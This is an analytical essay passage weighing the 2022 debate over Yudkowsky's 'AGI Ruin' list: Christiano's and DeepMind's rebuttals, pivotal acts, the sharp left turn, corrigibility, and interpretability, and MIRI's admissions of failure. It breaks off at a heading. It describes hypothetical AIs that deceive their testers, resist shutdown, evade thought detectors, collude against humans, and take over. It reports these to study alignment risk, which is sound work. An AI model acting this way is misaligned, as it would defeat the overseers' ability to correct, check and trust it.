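Christiano was nearly as gloomy about governments. He wrote that a policy of not building powerful AI would need a kind of international cooperation that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In 2019 he had thought humanity had a 50% chance of rising to a challenge like this, but the COVID-19 pandemic had made him less confident.

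Commenters under his post cited the pandemic as evidence for both sides. One reader noted that early government responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan, so people were capable of acting sensibly. Another answered that COVID had been an easier test because governments had dealt with a similar virus before, good masks and closed borders were easy measures by comparison, and a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it. Both points seem partly right. The variation between countries is a decent reason to doubt that failure against AI is nearly certain, though a poor one to expect success.

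The team at DeepMind was divided. One respondent thought worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that Western AI laboratories could feasibly cooperate, and that this might be enough to buy time or even end the period of danger. Another wrote that extreme things can happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme enough. Respondents also objected to Yudkowsky's dismissal of weak systems, partly because a limited AI might help people cooperate. If it helped governments restrain AI developers, it could push back the deadline for solving alignment.

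### An act large enough to stop everyone else

Yudkowsky argued that, with rivals so close behind, building one safe AGI would not save anyone unless its owners used it to stop the others. He called an action powerful enough to do this a pivotal act, and his standard example was to "burn all GPUs" in the world. He said he did not advocate this. He used it as a mild overestimate of the power required because he thought the real candidates were too unacceptable in public debate to name.

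Yudkowsky argued in the List that no weak and safe pivotal act exists. People cannot currently stop every other AGI project by their own efforts, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable and do not want to be stopped. So the AI has to work out something its owners could not, and a system able to do that is able to do great harm. He did not think builders could give a system only the useful part of that ability, just as nobody can make a program that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones. He compared an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only as long as its design actively keeps it from melting down. He allowed that it would be "cool" to have GPT-4, then OpenAI's next language model, post well-informed arguments on Twitter, but said this would not prevent the next laboratory from killing everyone.

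Yudkowsky's critics liked this part of the argument least. Christiano called the whole notion misguided. He argued that aligned systems could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and take up the resources and opportunities that a hostile system would need to grow explosively. Each would lower the risk a little, and none would have to be decisive. He also objected that a company with enough hard power to take away the world's computer chips could dictate anything else it wanted, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that winning restrictions on chips through ordinary policy work would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than survival was by Yudkowsky's overall estimate.

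The need for a pivotal act was also among the items the DeepMind team rejected most. Its members agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but not that a few people must do it with one sudden, unilateral action. One member thought Yudkowsky had the situation nearly backwards. This respondent wrote that a tiny group wants to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and the vast majority of the world would support not building it, so the better use of AI is to help the majority get its way.

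Several respondents accepted that a weak pivotal act is impossible if the phrase means a single powerful action that prevents any other AGI, but they disputed the need for such an action. Yudkowsky objects that a milder measure leaves the next careless builder free to act. That is a good argument against each measure alone, but he did much less to show that ten of them together would fail.

### Abilities that outlast good intentions

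Developers have to train an AI in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous conditions it has never encountered. They cannot teach it not to kill people by letting it kill them and penalising it afterwards, or let it practise burning the world's GPUs a thousand times. Yudkowsky expected the AI's abilities to carry over but not its good behaviour.

One reason is that training a machine on a score does not make that score its goal. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only on how many copies of their genes they passed on, but it produced creatures that enjoy food and sex and that invented contraception once they were clever enough. The score is also unreliable. Human raters make predictable mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what they reward learns their mistakes too. Such a system could also get high scores by deceiving or replacing the raters.

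He then claimed in the List that training corrects false beliefs better than it corrects wrong goals. A machine with a false belief about the world makes wrong predictions, which lower its score, and training fixes the belief. But training doesn't fix a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every training case. Suppose that in ten thousand practice conversations the true answer is always the one that pleases the customer. A machine that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to please people then get identical scores, so training can't favour one over the other. Their answers differ only later, when the truth is unwelcome.

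Soares named the moment when this happens the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* he imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many video games and simulated worlds. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI starts to reason well in fields far from its training, such as biotechnology. It keeps its habit of judging situations realistically, which is useful everywhere, but stops accepting removal, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

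Soares compared good reasoning to a well that many different kinds of training slide a system into, just as counting apples and sharing out pebbles teach the same arithmetic. But learning to reason well does not determine what a system aims at, and he knew of no comparable well that pulls its aims towards ours. He thought a system's abilities could grow this way without it redesigning itself, just as humans have far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to rewire their own brains.

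Yudkowsky also expected the safeguards on an AI to fail at about the same time, and he compared this to human history. Farming arrived about 40,000 years into what he counted as a 50,000-year human takeoff, and it did not break the links between human desires and reproduction. Modern technology came late and developed quickly, and many of those links then broke at about the same time.

Christiano accepted much of this, including that training a system on a reward does not generally make it want the reward, and that a system learns how the world works more robustly than it learns to be nice. But he thought animal breeding was a better analogy than evolution, because people can shape training deliberately. He thought humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly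 humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond current human abilities. He also saw no reason to expect a sudden jump between safe and dangerous conditions, since builders can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases.

A DeepMind respondent similarly asked why anyone would rely on behaviour carrying over when they could train for what they want in the dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky's answer is that one bad result there kills the trainers, so they would need situations similar enough to the dangerous ones to teach the right lesson, but where they could survive a failure. Gradual training provides such situations only if abilities improve smoothly rather than in jumps. The DeepMind team disagreed about whether abilities carry over further than alignment. One member suggested that "help this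 agent" might be a fairly simple aim for a machine to learn, and another suggested that training might pull some systems towards alignment.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, later objected to the evolutionary argument. He attributed humans' sudden rise to their passing on ideas at a far higher rate than other animals. Language models already take in human ideas at a high rate, so he expected no similar jump from them. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, replies that people also advance by judging which ideas make sense and building on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data. An AI that gained this ability in full could go far beyond what it had learned from people. The review also calls evolution a poor analogy for training, but its conclusion is still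 mostly pessimistic.

Another dispute was about whether builders can direct a machine's goal at things in the world rather than at its own inputs, such as a camera picture that looks right. Yudkowsky wrote that no known method can do this. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that people care about things in the world all the time, and that children, for example, still care about animals after learning that animals consist of cells. Somebody replied that evolution shows only that minds can come to care about real things, because nobody chose which things humans would care about, and the builders of an AGI need to choose.

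These arguments make failure plausible, but it is hard to see how they could make it nearly certain. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said that no particularly compelling argument shows that AI systems end up with catastrophic goals by default, but that the suggestive arguments justify a significant effort to prevent that.

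### Would smaller failures come first?

Yudkowsky's stories mostly go from a promising laboratory to universal death in one step. Christiano thought this would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI, but he considered it very unlikely in the real world. He argued that before any system can overpower humanity with microscopic machines, other systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He also did not expect AI systems to hide their abilities while waiting to attack, because training that rewards impressive performance selects against systems that hold back. And by the time AI could double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. On this view, people would encounter failures while they were still survivable and would have more help fixing them.

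A commenter who was more worried than Christiano described how this slower future might look in 2035. Humans are still in control and rely on large bureaucracies of cheap, very clever AIs that lack certain key skills. Minor disasters have served as warnings, and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had 13 more years, and ten times as many brilliant researchers have at least five years' experience. The commenter gave that world a better than even chance of a good outcome but did not expect to live in it, because they thought events would probably come sooner and move faster. Christiano's own guess was a 15% chance of a "singularity" (a point at which AI transforms everything) by 2030, and 40% by 2040.

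Somebody else replied that the slow picture relies too much on the language models of 2022. People were also working on machines that plan and figure things out more as a brain does. Such a design might take only a couple of years to go from being the field's leading method to being able to destroy the world, or might take no time at all if few people noticed it before it worked. The warnings from earlier systems would then be about the wrong kind of machine. (A reader who went back over these arguments in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* noted that the sharp gain in abilities had still not come, although researchers were already using AI models very heavily in AI research and development.)

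Even with slow development, Christiano expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. He also thought people might not agree about the danger until AI systems already posed it. Smaller failures would help only if people understood them and acted quickly, so Christiano's argument is a better reply to Yudkowsky's scientific claims than to his view of institutions.

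### Machines that let people switch them off

Developers could survive many mistakes if an AI let them correct it. Accepting correction or shutdown in this way is called corrigibility. Yudkowsky thought it was unnatural for any system that chooses actions for their results, since "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He reported in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that MIRI had tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it.

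A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A machine gets 10 points for delivering a cup of coffee and none for being switched off, so it scores higher by blocking its off switch. If its designers raise the score for being switched off to 12, it scores higher by pressing the switch itself. If they make the two scores equal, it has no reason to block the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and any small change in the score for coffee would lead it to either block the switch or press it.

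Yudkowsky thought that training the machine to accept shutdown anyway would be like teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that had already learned the general rules of arithmetic. The system might give the desired answer during training, but it would probably stop doing so on new problems, because that answer conflicted with everything else it had learned.

The main alternative is to build a machine that pursues what humanity would want on full reflection, so that nobody needs to correct it. Yudkowsky considered this even less workable on a first try because human values are too complicated. He thought people persuaded themselves that alignment was feasible by switching between the two approaches, answering objections to each with the advantages of the other.

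The DeepMind team largely agreed that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing results, which makes this one of Yudkowsky's better supported claims. But some members thought builders could avoid making systems that care only about results. A person can want to finish a job and still accept that the employer may cancel it. One respondent disagreed with what they took to be Yudkowsky's view, that everything tends towards caring only about results. The team saw little sign that the field was confusing the two approaches. It was working on corrigible systems and thought the difficulties might be overcome.

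Christiano also objected to Yudkowsky's use of MIRI's lack of a formula as evidence that the problem is hard. He wrote that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely, so its failure here was not much evidence about corrigibility. Society had spent very little effort on alignment, and in his view people mostly did not know how hard it was. The failed search could mean either that the problem would defeat anyone or that a small group attacked an ordinary problem in an unpromising way. In the List, Yudkowsky did not give readers the information they would need to tell which, such as which formulas MIRI had tried and why each one failed.

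### Looking inside and testing

Yudkowsky expected every way of checking a system's safety before running it to fall short, so builders could not rely on discarding the unsafe ones and trying again. A dangerous machine can behave well on purpose while people are testing it, so good behaviour proves little. Researchers could graph where a network directs its attention, he wrote in the List, but could not yet tell whether it was planning to kill anyone. Even if they found such a plan in a medium-strength system, they would not know how to build a strong system without one, and a rival would go ahead two years later.

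He also warned against using a detector of bad thoughts as a training target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training could produce 1,000 well-behaved systems, of which only 100 have honest motives, and that a detector catches 99% of the other 900. Nine bad systems then pass along with the 100 good ones, so builders who pick at random among those that pass choose a safe one about 92% of the time. But if they keep adjusting one system until the detector stops flagging it, they could end up with any system that passes, including one of those nine. The 92% no longer applies, because the result depends on whether training reaches honest motives or well-hidden bad ones more easily.

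Yudkowsky doubted that people could rely on checking an AI's plans instead of its motives, because he thought any plan powerful enough to save the world would depend on facts the checkers did not know. He wrote that somebody in the thirteenth century who was shown the design of an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out. Using a second AI as the checker did not reassure him. He imagined one AI that secretly wants to make staples and designs microscopic equipment, and another that secretly wants to make paperclips and has to approve the design. The two could agree to share the universe between them and leave humans out.

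Christiano replied that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in virtually every field of research and development. Two DeepMind respondents also rejected the claim that no checkable output could save the world, one for this reason and the other because the claim assumes a pivotal act. That assumption matters a lot because a secret plan to disable the world's computers with new machinery might well be impossible to check, whereas people can examine the arguments for a proposed method of training safer AIs and test it on small systems. If better research could end the danger, people may never need to approve a plan they cannot follow.

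Christiano thought AIs could check each other without being on our side. He argued that builders could keep searching until they found an AI that raised compelling objections to another's proposals, whatever it might privately prefer. He doubted that early machines would understand each other's code well enough to make binding secret deals, because the machines would be too messy. Yudkowsky answered that machines capable of saving the world would also be capable of manipulating their judges. Christiano expected AIs to become good at research at about the same time as they became good at persuasion, and perhaps earlier, because builders would be training them for research.

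He was also more hopeful about interpreting neural networks, and thought Yudkowsky was mostly ignorant of current research on it. Several DeepMind respondents expected better tools, though one was unsure whether they would come in time. Another respondent thought Yudkowsky badly undersold what such tools could do even without a method for building safe systems, because conclusive evidence that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would change the whole conversation about AI risk, and rivals might then not go ahead. In Yudkowsky's example from the dignity post, DeepMind's managers hear a warning and carry on, but the warning they hear is uncertain.

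### Which premises carry the conclusion

The conclusion holds only if people get a single critical try, time is limited, and good behaviour in training does not carry over to real use. Yudkowsky himself expected people to succeed if they had unlimited retries and a century to use them. If good behaviour did carry over, builders could train a system under safe conditions and then use it.

The pivotal act matters to the argument because it determines how powerful the first safe system has to be. If treaties, better research and many modest uses of AI can hold other builders back, people can manage with weaker systems whose work they can check. The claims about carry-over and inspection then become much weaker. Corrigibility and inspection matter because a dependable solution to either would give people something like retries. The argument holds only if both solutions are missing when they are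 needed, but it doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's explanation of why.

The DeepMind team's summary of its ratings shows that support was uneven. The table gives the items the team singled out from the first 36, with their numbers in the List.

| Part of the argument | Most agreement | Most division | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical try | No ceiling at human level (1); a superintelligence could easily take over (2); some problems appear only in dangerous settings (14) | Many problems appear only above some level of intelligence (13) | |
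| Time limit | | The world cannot simply decide not to build AGI (4); weak systems are not enough (5) | |
| Pivotal act | Useful abilities spread to unwanted uses (8) | No weak pivotal act exists (7); a pivotal act needs a dangerous system (9) | A pivotal act is necessary (6) |
| Carry-over from training | Training on a goal does not instil it (16); no reliable signal of alignment exists (18) | Fast gains break many safeguards together (15); builders cannot control inner properties (17); abilities carry over further than alignment (21); alignment has no simple core (22) | |
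| Corrigibility | It conflicts with pursuing results (23) | | People confuse two unworkable approaches (24) |
| Inspection and containment | People cannot foresee all of an AI's options (28); human weaknesses make containment difficult (36) | No checkable output can save the world (30); imitating human language is not enough (32); AIs think in alien concepts (33); several AIs can act as one (35) | |

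The team mostly accepted that a badly aligned superintelligence would be deadly and that training does not reliably produce the intended goal. Its members disagreed about the claims that would make a serious danger nearly certain, such as the claims that cooperating or using weaker systems is impossible.

The odds depend heavily on how the difficulties combine. Soares wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* that success requires clearing a variety of technical, political and moral hurdles, though he allowed that enough technical mastery might make up for failures elsewhere. If there are five independent hurdles and people have an even chance at each, they clear all five about 3% of the time. Christiano stressed that hopes can also be alternatives. If any one of five independent approaches would be enough, and each has an even chance, at least one works about 97% of the time. The truth is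 presumably somewhere between, since most approaches need several things to go right and some can make up for the failure of others. Yudkowsky treated each difficulty as enough to make most proposals fail. He spent much less effort on whether researchers could combine or repair proposals, which is a serious gap given how confident his conclusion was.

Christiano gave his own figures in April 2023, in *I'm often asked: "what's the probability of a really bad outcome from AI?"* He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that AIs build. He thought the 15% would be nearer 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. He gave an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most humans, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that the numbers changed from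 day to day and were good to only about half a significant figure. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the problem would be real and hard to fix. A reader who later reviewed his reply to the List wrote that most people working on the problem held beliefs closer to Christiano's than to Yudkowsky's.

This disagreement also affects what MIRI's leaders could have been admitting. If Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty, probably no research plan available to a small nonprofit would have succeeded. If Christiano was closer to the truth, other approaches had a reasonable chance all along, and it is fair to ask why MIRI did not pursue them.

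## What the posts admit about MIRI's and the field's own choices

Yudkowsky raised the question of what else MIRI could have done in the dignity post, and he answered it in MIRI's favour. It helps to judge his answer against a fixed test. Someone who admits a strategic failure has to accept four things:

- They missed their goal.
- A plan they chose was a cause of missing it.
- A better plan was available when they chose.
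- They are responsible for the choice.

A chess player who says only that she lost has admitted that her plan failed. If she adds that her opponent would have beaten any opening, she is denying that a better plan existed, so she has not admitted a mistake.

### MIRI's own research

Near the start of the dignity post, Yudkowsky wrote that "MIRI didn't solve AGI alignment and at least knows that it didn't". He was sad that Earth would probably fail, but not that MIRI had tried. He thought nobody could have been sure beforehand that the problems would be too hard, and that it would have been much sadder to die wondering whether a serious effort might have been enough. He asked "What were we supposed to do instead", and the only alternative he offered was to pick easy, irrelevant problems and enjoy an illusion of progress.

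He also claimed that, as a result of the work, some people now understood why training a machine to look friendly does not make it friendly, although he expected nobody to listen to them in the end.

This is a good defence of trying, but it is weaker as a defence of the research MIRI chose. Yudkowsky compared that research with no research and with fake research, but not with other serious attempts, such as studying trained neural networks or campaigning in public. A plan with a 1% chance of success is much better than nothing, but it is still the wrong choice if a plan with a 3% chance is available.

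In the same post, Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's schemes and expected little from Olah's work. If he was right about both, MIRI probably passed up nothing better in technical research. But his defence of MIRI then depends on his low opinion of other people's research, which those researchers dispute. He even called MIRI's effort the only attempt at the real problems that anyone would ever make.

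Yudkowsky accepted that MIRI had missed its goal but rejected the idea that it should have done something else. Soares had gone slightly further in 2020, when he listed flaws in the theory among the possible reasons for the disappointing results. When a reader cited MIRI's two decades of failure as proof that alignment is hard, a research scientist at Google DeepMind replied more firmly that MIRI had failed partly because its people were wrong.

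### Successors and students

Yudkowsky faulted himself more for failing to produce anyone who could replace him. In the List he wrote that he had known he lacked the physical stamina to be a star researcher, and that he had "tried really really hard to replace myself" before his health got worse. Twenty-one years after he began, he was still the one writing the list. He most wanted to pass on the ability to notice a fatal difficulty unprompted, but he admitted he did not know how to train it.

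He names no better plan here. He tried, failed, and still had no idea what would have worked, so he is confessing to failure at a task that perhaps nobody could have done. With his less safe admirers, however, he says he should have warned them not to try. That is an admission of a wrong choice, but it concerns how some of his followers might behave in a crisis and has little to do with why alignment remained unsolved.

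Neither post discusses whether the method of recruitment was at fault. MIRI spent about six years building a community around Yudkowsky's writing, and people who enter a field because one author persuaded them may keep waiting for that author to find the next problem. Yudkowsky complained in the List about such people, who had sat around until somebody handed them a convincing argument. He may therefore have caused part of the shortage himself, though this is only a guess, since nobody knows what a differently recruited field would have looked like.

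An exchange in the comments on the List shows how hard it can be to tell a bad idea from a bad attempt at it. A reader suggested an interactive version in which players try to align an AI by various routes, all of which end in everyone's death, with detailed explanations of why. Someone replied that Arbital had been meant to support projects like this and had failed. Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, and Yudkowsky had contributed to it. Another commenter objected that Arbital had needed many things to go right at once, with one particular team at one particular time, so its failure was weak evidence against similar projects. One could also argue that MIRI's lack of success is weak evidence against research like its own.

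### Years of not alarming people

Yudkowsky's remark about public silence comes closer to a full admission than anything else he says about himself. He wrote that his own policy of not panicking people "hasn't particularly worked". He also named the alternative, talking plainly, and he thought that in the worlds with any real hope left, people survive partly because they talked about the danger.

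Yudkowsky said that silence had failed to help, "like everything else I've tried", but he did not admit that it had done any harm. He also justified speaking plainly by saying that no plans remained for a panic to disrupt, which implies that keeping quiet may have been sensible while there were still plans.

Yudkowsky later supplied some of the missing evidence himself, in the comments under Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. A reader mentioned having written a private list of disagreements when the List came out. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private, and whether people were afraid to voice disagreement until Christiano did. He thought similar hesitation explained why the tone of discussions about AI safety had shifted so quickly once he had spoken out.

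If he was right about that, his earlier restraint probably kept other worried people quiet too, and he could have chosen to speak up sooner. He did not draw this conclusion, and he would not have considered it very important, because he did not think getting people to listen was the main problem.

### Why the community avoided pivotal acts

In June 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI went further than Yudkowsky in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the List. He wrote that rationalists and effective altruists had for years mostly avoided thinking about pivotal acts, even though most LessWrong readers would have agreed that somebody will destroy the world if many groups deploy AGI, which is the premise that makes a pivotal act seem necessary.

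He blamed two habits of mind. Some people treated alignment as a mathematical puzzle or a science fiction scenario, and so didn't feel they had to work out what humanity should do from start to finish. Others took the subject seriously but worried about what it was acceptable to say, and pivotal acts sound strange and frightening. As a remedy, he suggested that readers imagine running the first project to develop AGI and ask what they would want to have prepared two or six years in advance.

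One commenter admitted avoiding the subject because discussing it might give bad people ideas, and because others who were better at mathematics and philosophy were presumably considering it in private. The commenter thought relying on those others was "plausibly a dereliction of duty". Bensinger replied that effective altruists' caution had done more harm than good and that they should change tactics. He added that "we very probably should have done things differently from the get-go."

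That sentence nearly passes the test. Bensinger names a habit that people chose, says it did harm, gives the alternative, and includes himself among those responsible. But he was describing how the community discussed strategy, not MIRI's research. He did not mention MIRI's secrecy policy, which reflected a similar caution. He also did not tell people to publish everything. He advised them to think about a dangerous topic alone, discuss it privately with friends, and post about it only as the value of doing so became clear.

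He attributed the silence partly to the leading people being very few and very busy, so that important tasks went undone while everyone assumed someone was handling them. Another commenter under the List gave the example of a person with an idea for regulating medical AI. That person might leave it to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, even though the institute works on national security and has no interest in medical regulation.

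One reader disputed that the avoidance was a mistake, arguing that many alignment researchers expected the slower course of events that Christiano described, in which the task is to keep careful projects in the lead and catch failures in time. If so, they had no plan for a situation they considered unlikely, which is a much smaller mistake than having no plan for the one they expected.

Someone asked whether researchers considered a sudden leap so unlikely, since Christiano put the chance of a "fast takeoff" at about 30%. The reader replied that Christiano used the term for something milder, in which the world economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over four years. That could happen without any one project gaining the enormous lead that a pivotal act requires. But the reader conceded that many people in the field had not thought about how to ensure overall success, by a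 pivotal act or otherwise. Bensinger's criticism seems fair to those people, though not to the researchers who had a different forecast.

### What Yudkowsky blamed on everyone else

The last seven items of the List, numbers 37 to 43, contain much more blame, nearly all of it directed at other people. In item 37, Yudkowsky described how young scientists start out optimistic about a hard problem, fail, and become the cynical veterans who warn the next generation. His example was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, whose organisers expected a chosen group of scientists to make significant progress on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. Most fields can tolerate this cycle, he argued, but when the first big failure kills everyone there will be no veterans, so people should adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance. He did not mention that MIRI's own founders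 had started with the same kind of optimism.

In item 38 he repeated his 2021 complaint that safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, and added that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. But he also wrote there that the real problems "are in fact out of reach", which undermines the complaint. If nobody could have solved the hard problems, the researchers did not doom humanity by choosing easy ones. He can still fault them for not trying, or for passing off easy work as important.

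In item 40, Yudkowsky doubted that funders could get good alignment research by paying famous geniuses five million dollars each. Such people usually come from fields where results quickly show who is right, and they may do worse without that feedback. He wrote that funders could not tell good work from bad either unless he stood over their shoulders, which he did not have the stamina to do. He had slightly more hope in promising large rewards afterwards to anyone who produced good work, and keeping these separate from grants to people who might produce it later. But somebody would still have to recognise the good work, which he had just written the field could not do.

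In items 42 and 43 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky claimed that worlds that survive have had a written plan for decades by this point, and that the people in charge look for its flaws themselves. Half of the people who would have gone into string theory there work on alignment instead. He wrote that most organisations on Earth had no plan because he had not taken the time to yell at them personally. He neither named MIRI nor exempted it, but the criticism applies to MIRI too, because it had still announced nothing to replace the research it gave up in 2020.

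| Who | Alleged fault | Better course named |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Did not solve alignment | None |
| Yudkowsky | Trained no successor | None |
| Yudkowsky | Failed to teach some admirers restraint | Warn them not to try |
| Yudkowsky | Kept quiet to avoid alarming people | Speak plainly, at least by 2022 |
| Rationalists and effective altruists (Bensinger's charge) | Avoided discussing pivotal acts | Think and argue about them from the start |
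| Safety researchers | Chose problems that lead to papers | Try the hard problems, though these are out of reach |
| Funders | Cannot judge research | Reward good work afterwards |
| AI organisations | Have no plan for survival | Write one and search it for flaws |

(The table leaves out the question of whether MIRI's leaders helped to bring the AI companies into being, which Yudkowsky did not discuss in these passages.)

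Bensinger also criticised the field while defending the List from a reader who found it unremarkable. Giving the reply he imagined Yudkowsky would make, and agreeing with it, he wrote that nearly all current alignment research rested on some false assumption that the List contradicts. He added that the field could have spent recent years on work that might help if it had recognised the List's technical points sooner. This claims that a better plan was available, but it fits poorly with the defence of MIRI, whose researchers knew about those difficulties all along and did not succeed either.

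### Was the safety field getting anywhere?

The DeepMind researchers who rated the List were divided over item 38. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, two of them said they couldn't evaluate it because the answer depends on who counts as part of the field. The definition matters because much AI safety work addresses the faults of present systems and was never meant to restrain a superintelligence. A critic who includes that work will find that most of the field is missing the point.

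Christiano agreed with much of the criticism. He wrote that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties, because people drift towards whatever is most tractable, and that relatively few researchers focus effectively on the technical problems that matter most for survival. He and Yudkowsky had similar views of the typical project, but Christiano thought the best projects had real prospects, while Yudkowsky thought they had almost none.

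Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge research by how far it has come or by how far it still has to go. One DeepMind respondent wrote that research into the inner workings of neural networks had made impressive strides, more than the respondent had expected in 2017, but was still a long way from understanding most of what happens inside them. An optimist can take comfort in that progress, but Yudkowsky cared only about how much was left to understand, because he thought a method that arrives after the first lethal system is useless, however fast it was improving.

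When Krakovna looked back at the survey a year or so later, the team was working on basically everything it had listed as a response to the List, including ways to avoid unaligned AGI through cooperation, better monitoring of what systems can do, and methods for limiting how single-mindedly they pursue results. She also saw some progress in designing tests of dangerous abilities, although it was not yet clear how well the tests measured what they were supposed to. This is decent evidence that the team took the problems seriously. It would not have moved Yudkowsky much, because he had never denied that the field was busy, only that it could tell real progress from the appearance of it. Neither side named a result that the other would have had to accept.

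The team rejected the complaint about the missing plan more firmly. Most members did not think a world needs the kind of plan Yudkowsky meant to survive. One wrote that, depending on what "plan" means, either one already existed or many surviving worlds do without one. In November 2022 Krakovna, who posts as Vika, gathered the team's thinking in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection that includes a review of the literature on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would probably not have called this a plan for saving the world, but it does show people looking for dangers without his prompting.

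Other replies were brief. One respondent disputed item 37 by citing drug regulators and overprotective parents as signs that humanity is generally quite averse to risk. Another responded to item 40's claim that hiring geniuses would not work by asking what anyone had tried, which is a fair question. We can learn little from the ratings for item 43, because some respondents rated only the survey's one-line summaries, and its summary of this item, that too few people have noticed or understood the risks, is far milder than what Yudkowsky wrote.

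### One man as the measure of a field

Yudkowsky's harshest inference was that he was the only person able to write the List, because nobody else had written it in the previous five years or so. In item 41, he wrote that reading it could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, since that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. He allowed that others might have had the knowledge but lacked the skill to put it clearly, and he counted this possibility as one of the places where a miracle could happen.

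A commenter under Christiano's reply called the idea "insane" and knew of no other field that works this way. Nobody expects climate scientists to have discovered climate change independently before they can help reduce it. Another reader pointed to physics, where many people who could never have derived the basics of quantum mechanics did useful work once they had learned them. Most of the DeepMind team made the same objection to item 39, and one member thought every existing research field contradicted the item.

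Yudkowsky would answer that alignment has no reliable feedback, so people who need prompting will overlook any danger that nobody has pointed out to them. That is a reason to want some people who can notice dangers unprompted, as he can, but it does not show that everyone needs this ability. A team can include a few people who are good at finding problems and many more who are good at solving them.

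Others doubted that the missing document showed anything. One DeepMind respondent claimed that they could have written the arguments on the List that seemed correct, and often already had. They did not find the List very useful compared with what existed, except for shocking people into action. Christiano thought the List was mainly a work of rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular duty to produce. He pointed to his own organisation's report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. By his count, it described at least ten difficulties as severe as the roughly twenty technical ones on the List, and only about half of them overlapped.

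A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why anyone other than Yudkowsky should be expected to write down Yudkowsky's thoughts, when books such as *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had already explained why safe AI is hard. Bensinger replied that humanity needed a complete and correct account that engineers could use, not another persuasive essay. He said a civilisation could die because its account left out one item or gave too little weight to three sentences of another. By that standard, Yudkowsky had not written such an account either, since he was certain that some of his analysis was mistaken.

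### The same verdict without the despair

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion about the field in 2023 by comparing headcounts. He estimated that perhaps 100,000 researchers were making AI more capable and about 300 were working full-time on technical safety, a ratio of roughly 300 to one. The share was somewhat higher at OpenAI, where about seven of 400 people, or one in 57, were on the team trying to align systems more capable than humans.

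He was equally critical of the research. He described Christiano's current work as an attempt to solve alignment with overly elaborate mathematical proofs. He compared studying the insides of neural networks to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before somebody switches it on. He doubted that abstract work like MIRI's would help at all. The most plausible plan he could find was to keep improving existing training methods and then use early AGIs to help with alignment research, and he found it embarrassing that there was nothing better.

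Yet Aschenbrenner was optimistic. He argued that the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure was almost no evidence that the problem is hard. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on alignment in billion-dollar projects, testing ideas on real systems. Yudkowsky had already rejected nearly every part of this plan, including the billion dollars and the hired talent. If Aschenbrenner was right, the field had a better plan available and failed to follow it, and MIRI's choice of abstract theory was one of the mistakes. His staffing figures alone cannot establish that, because a problem can be both neglected and too hard.

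One commenter on his post thought that even this diagnosis missed the main error, which was that effective altruists had been too hopeful about alignment and too pessimistic about stopping AI development. The commenter argued that people, companies and states are not aligned with one another, so aligning AI with all of them may be impossible even in principle, and that hope of a solution encourages the industry to continue and lets the public assume that clever people are handling the problem. Another reader objected that aligning AI with everyone was far too high a target, because a superintelligence that followed the wishes of almost any psychologically normal person would still leave humans reasonably well off.

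## What MIRI's leaders said about helping the AI labs to start

If hope about alignment encourages the AI industry, MIRI's warnings may have encouraged it too, by getting the founders of the leading companies interested in AGI. Yudkowsky did not discuss this possibility in either of his two main essays of 2022, although he named several companies in them. In the dignity post, he presented DeepMind and Facebook's laboratory as the likely destroyers of the world and mentioned Anthropic only as a company that might hold back. In *AGI Ruin*, he again usually cast Facebook as the culprit, and he complained that its AI leaders openly disdained all talk of safety.

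In the dignity post, Yudkowsky asked what else MIRI could have done in its research, but not where the companies had found their first money or their interest in AGI. He did not name OpenAI there, though he had written the year before that its launch had wrecked humanity's chances. MIRI later published an edited version of the List with a new passage in which he accused the builders of AGI of checking their work less carefully than engineers check an ordinary bridge. He was criticizing how the companies behave, and he did not discuss how they began.

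### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

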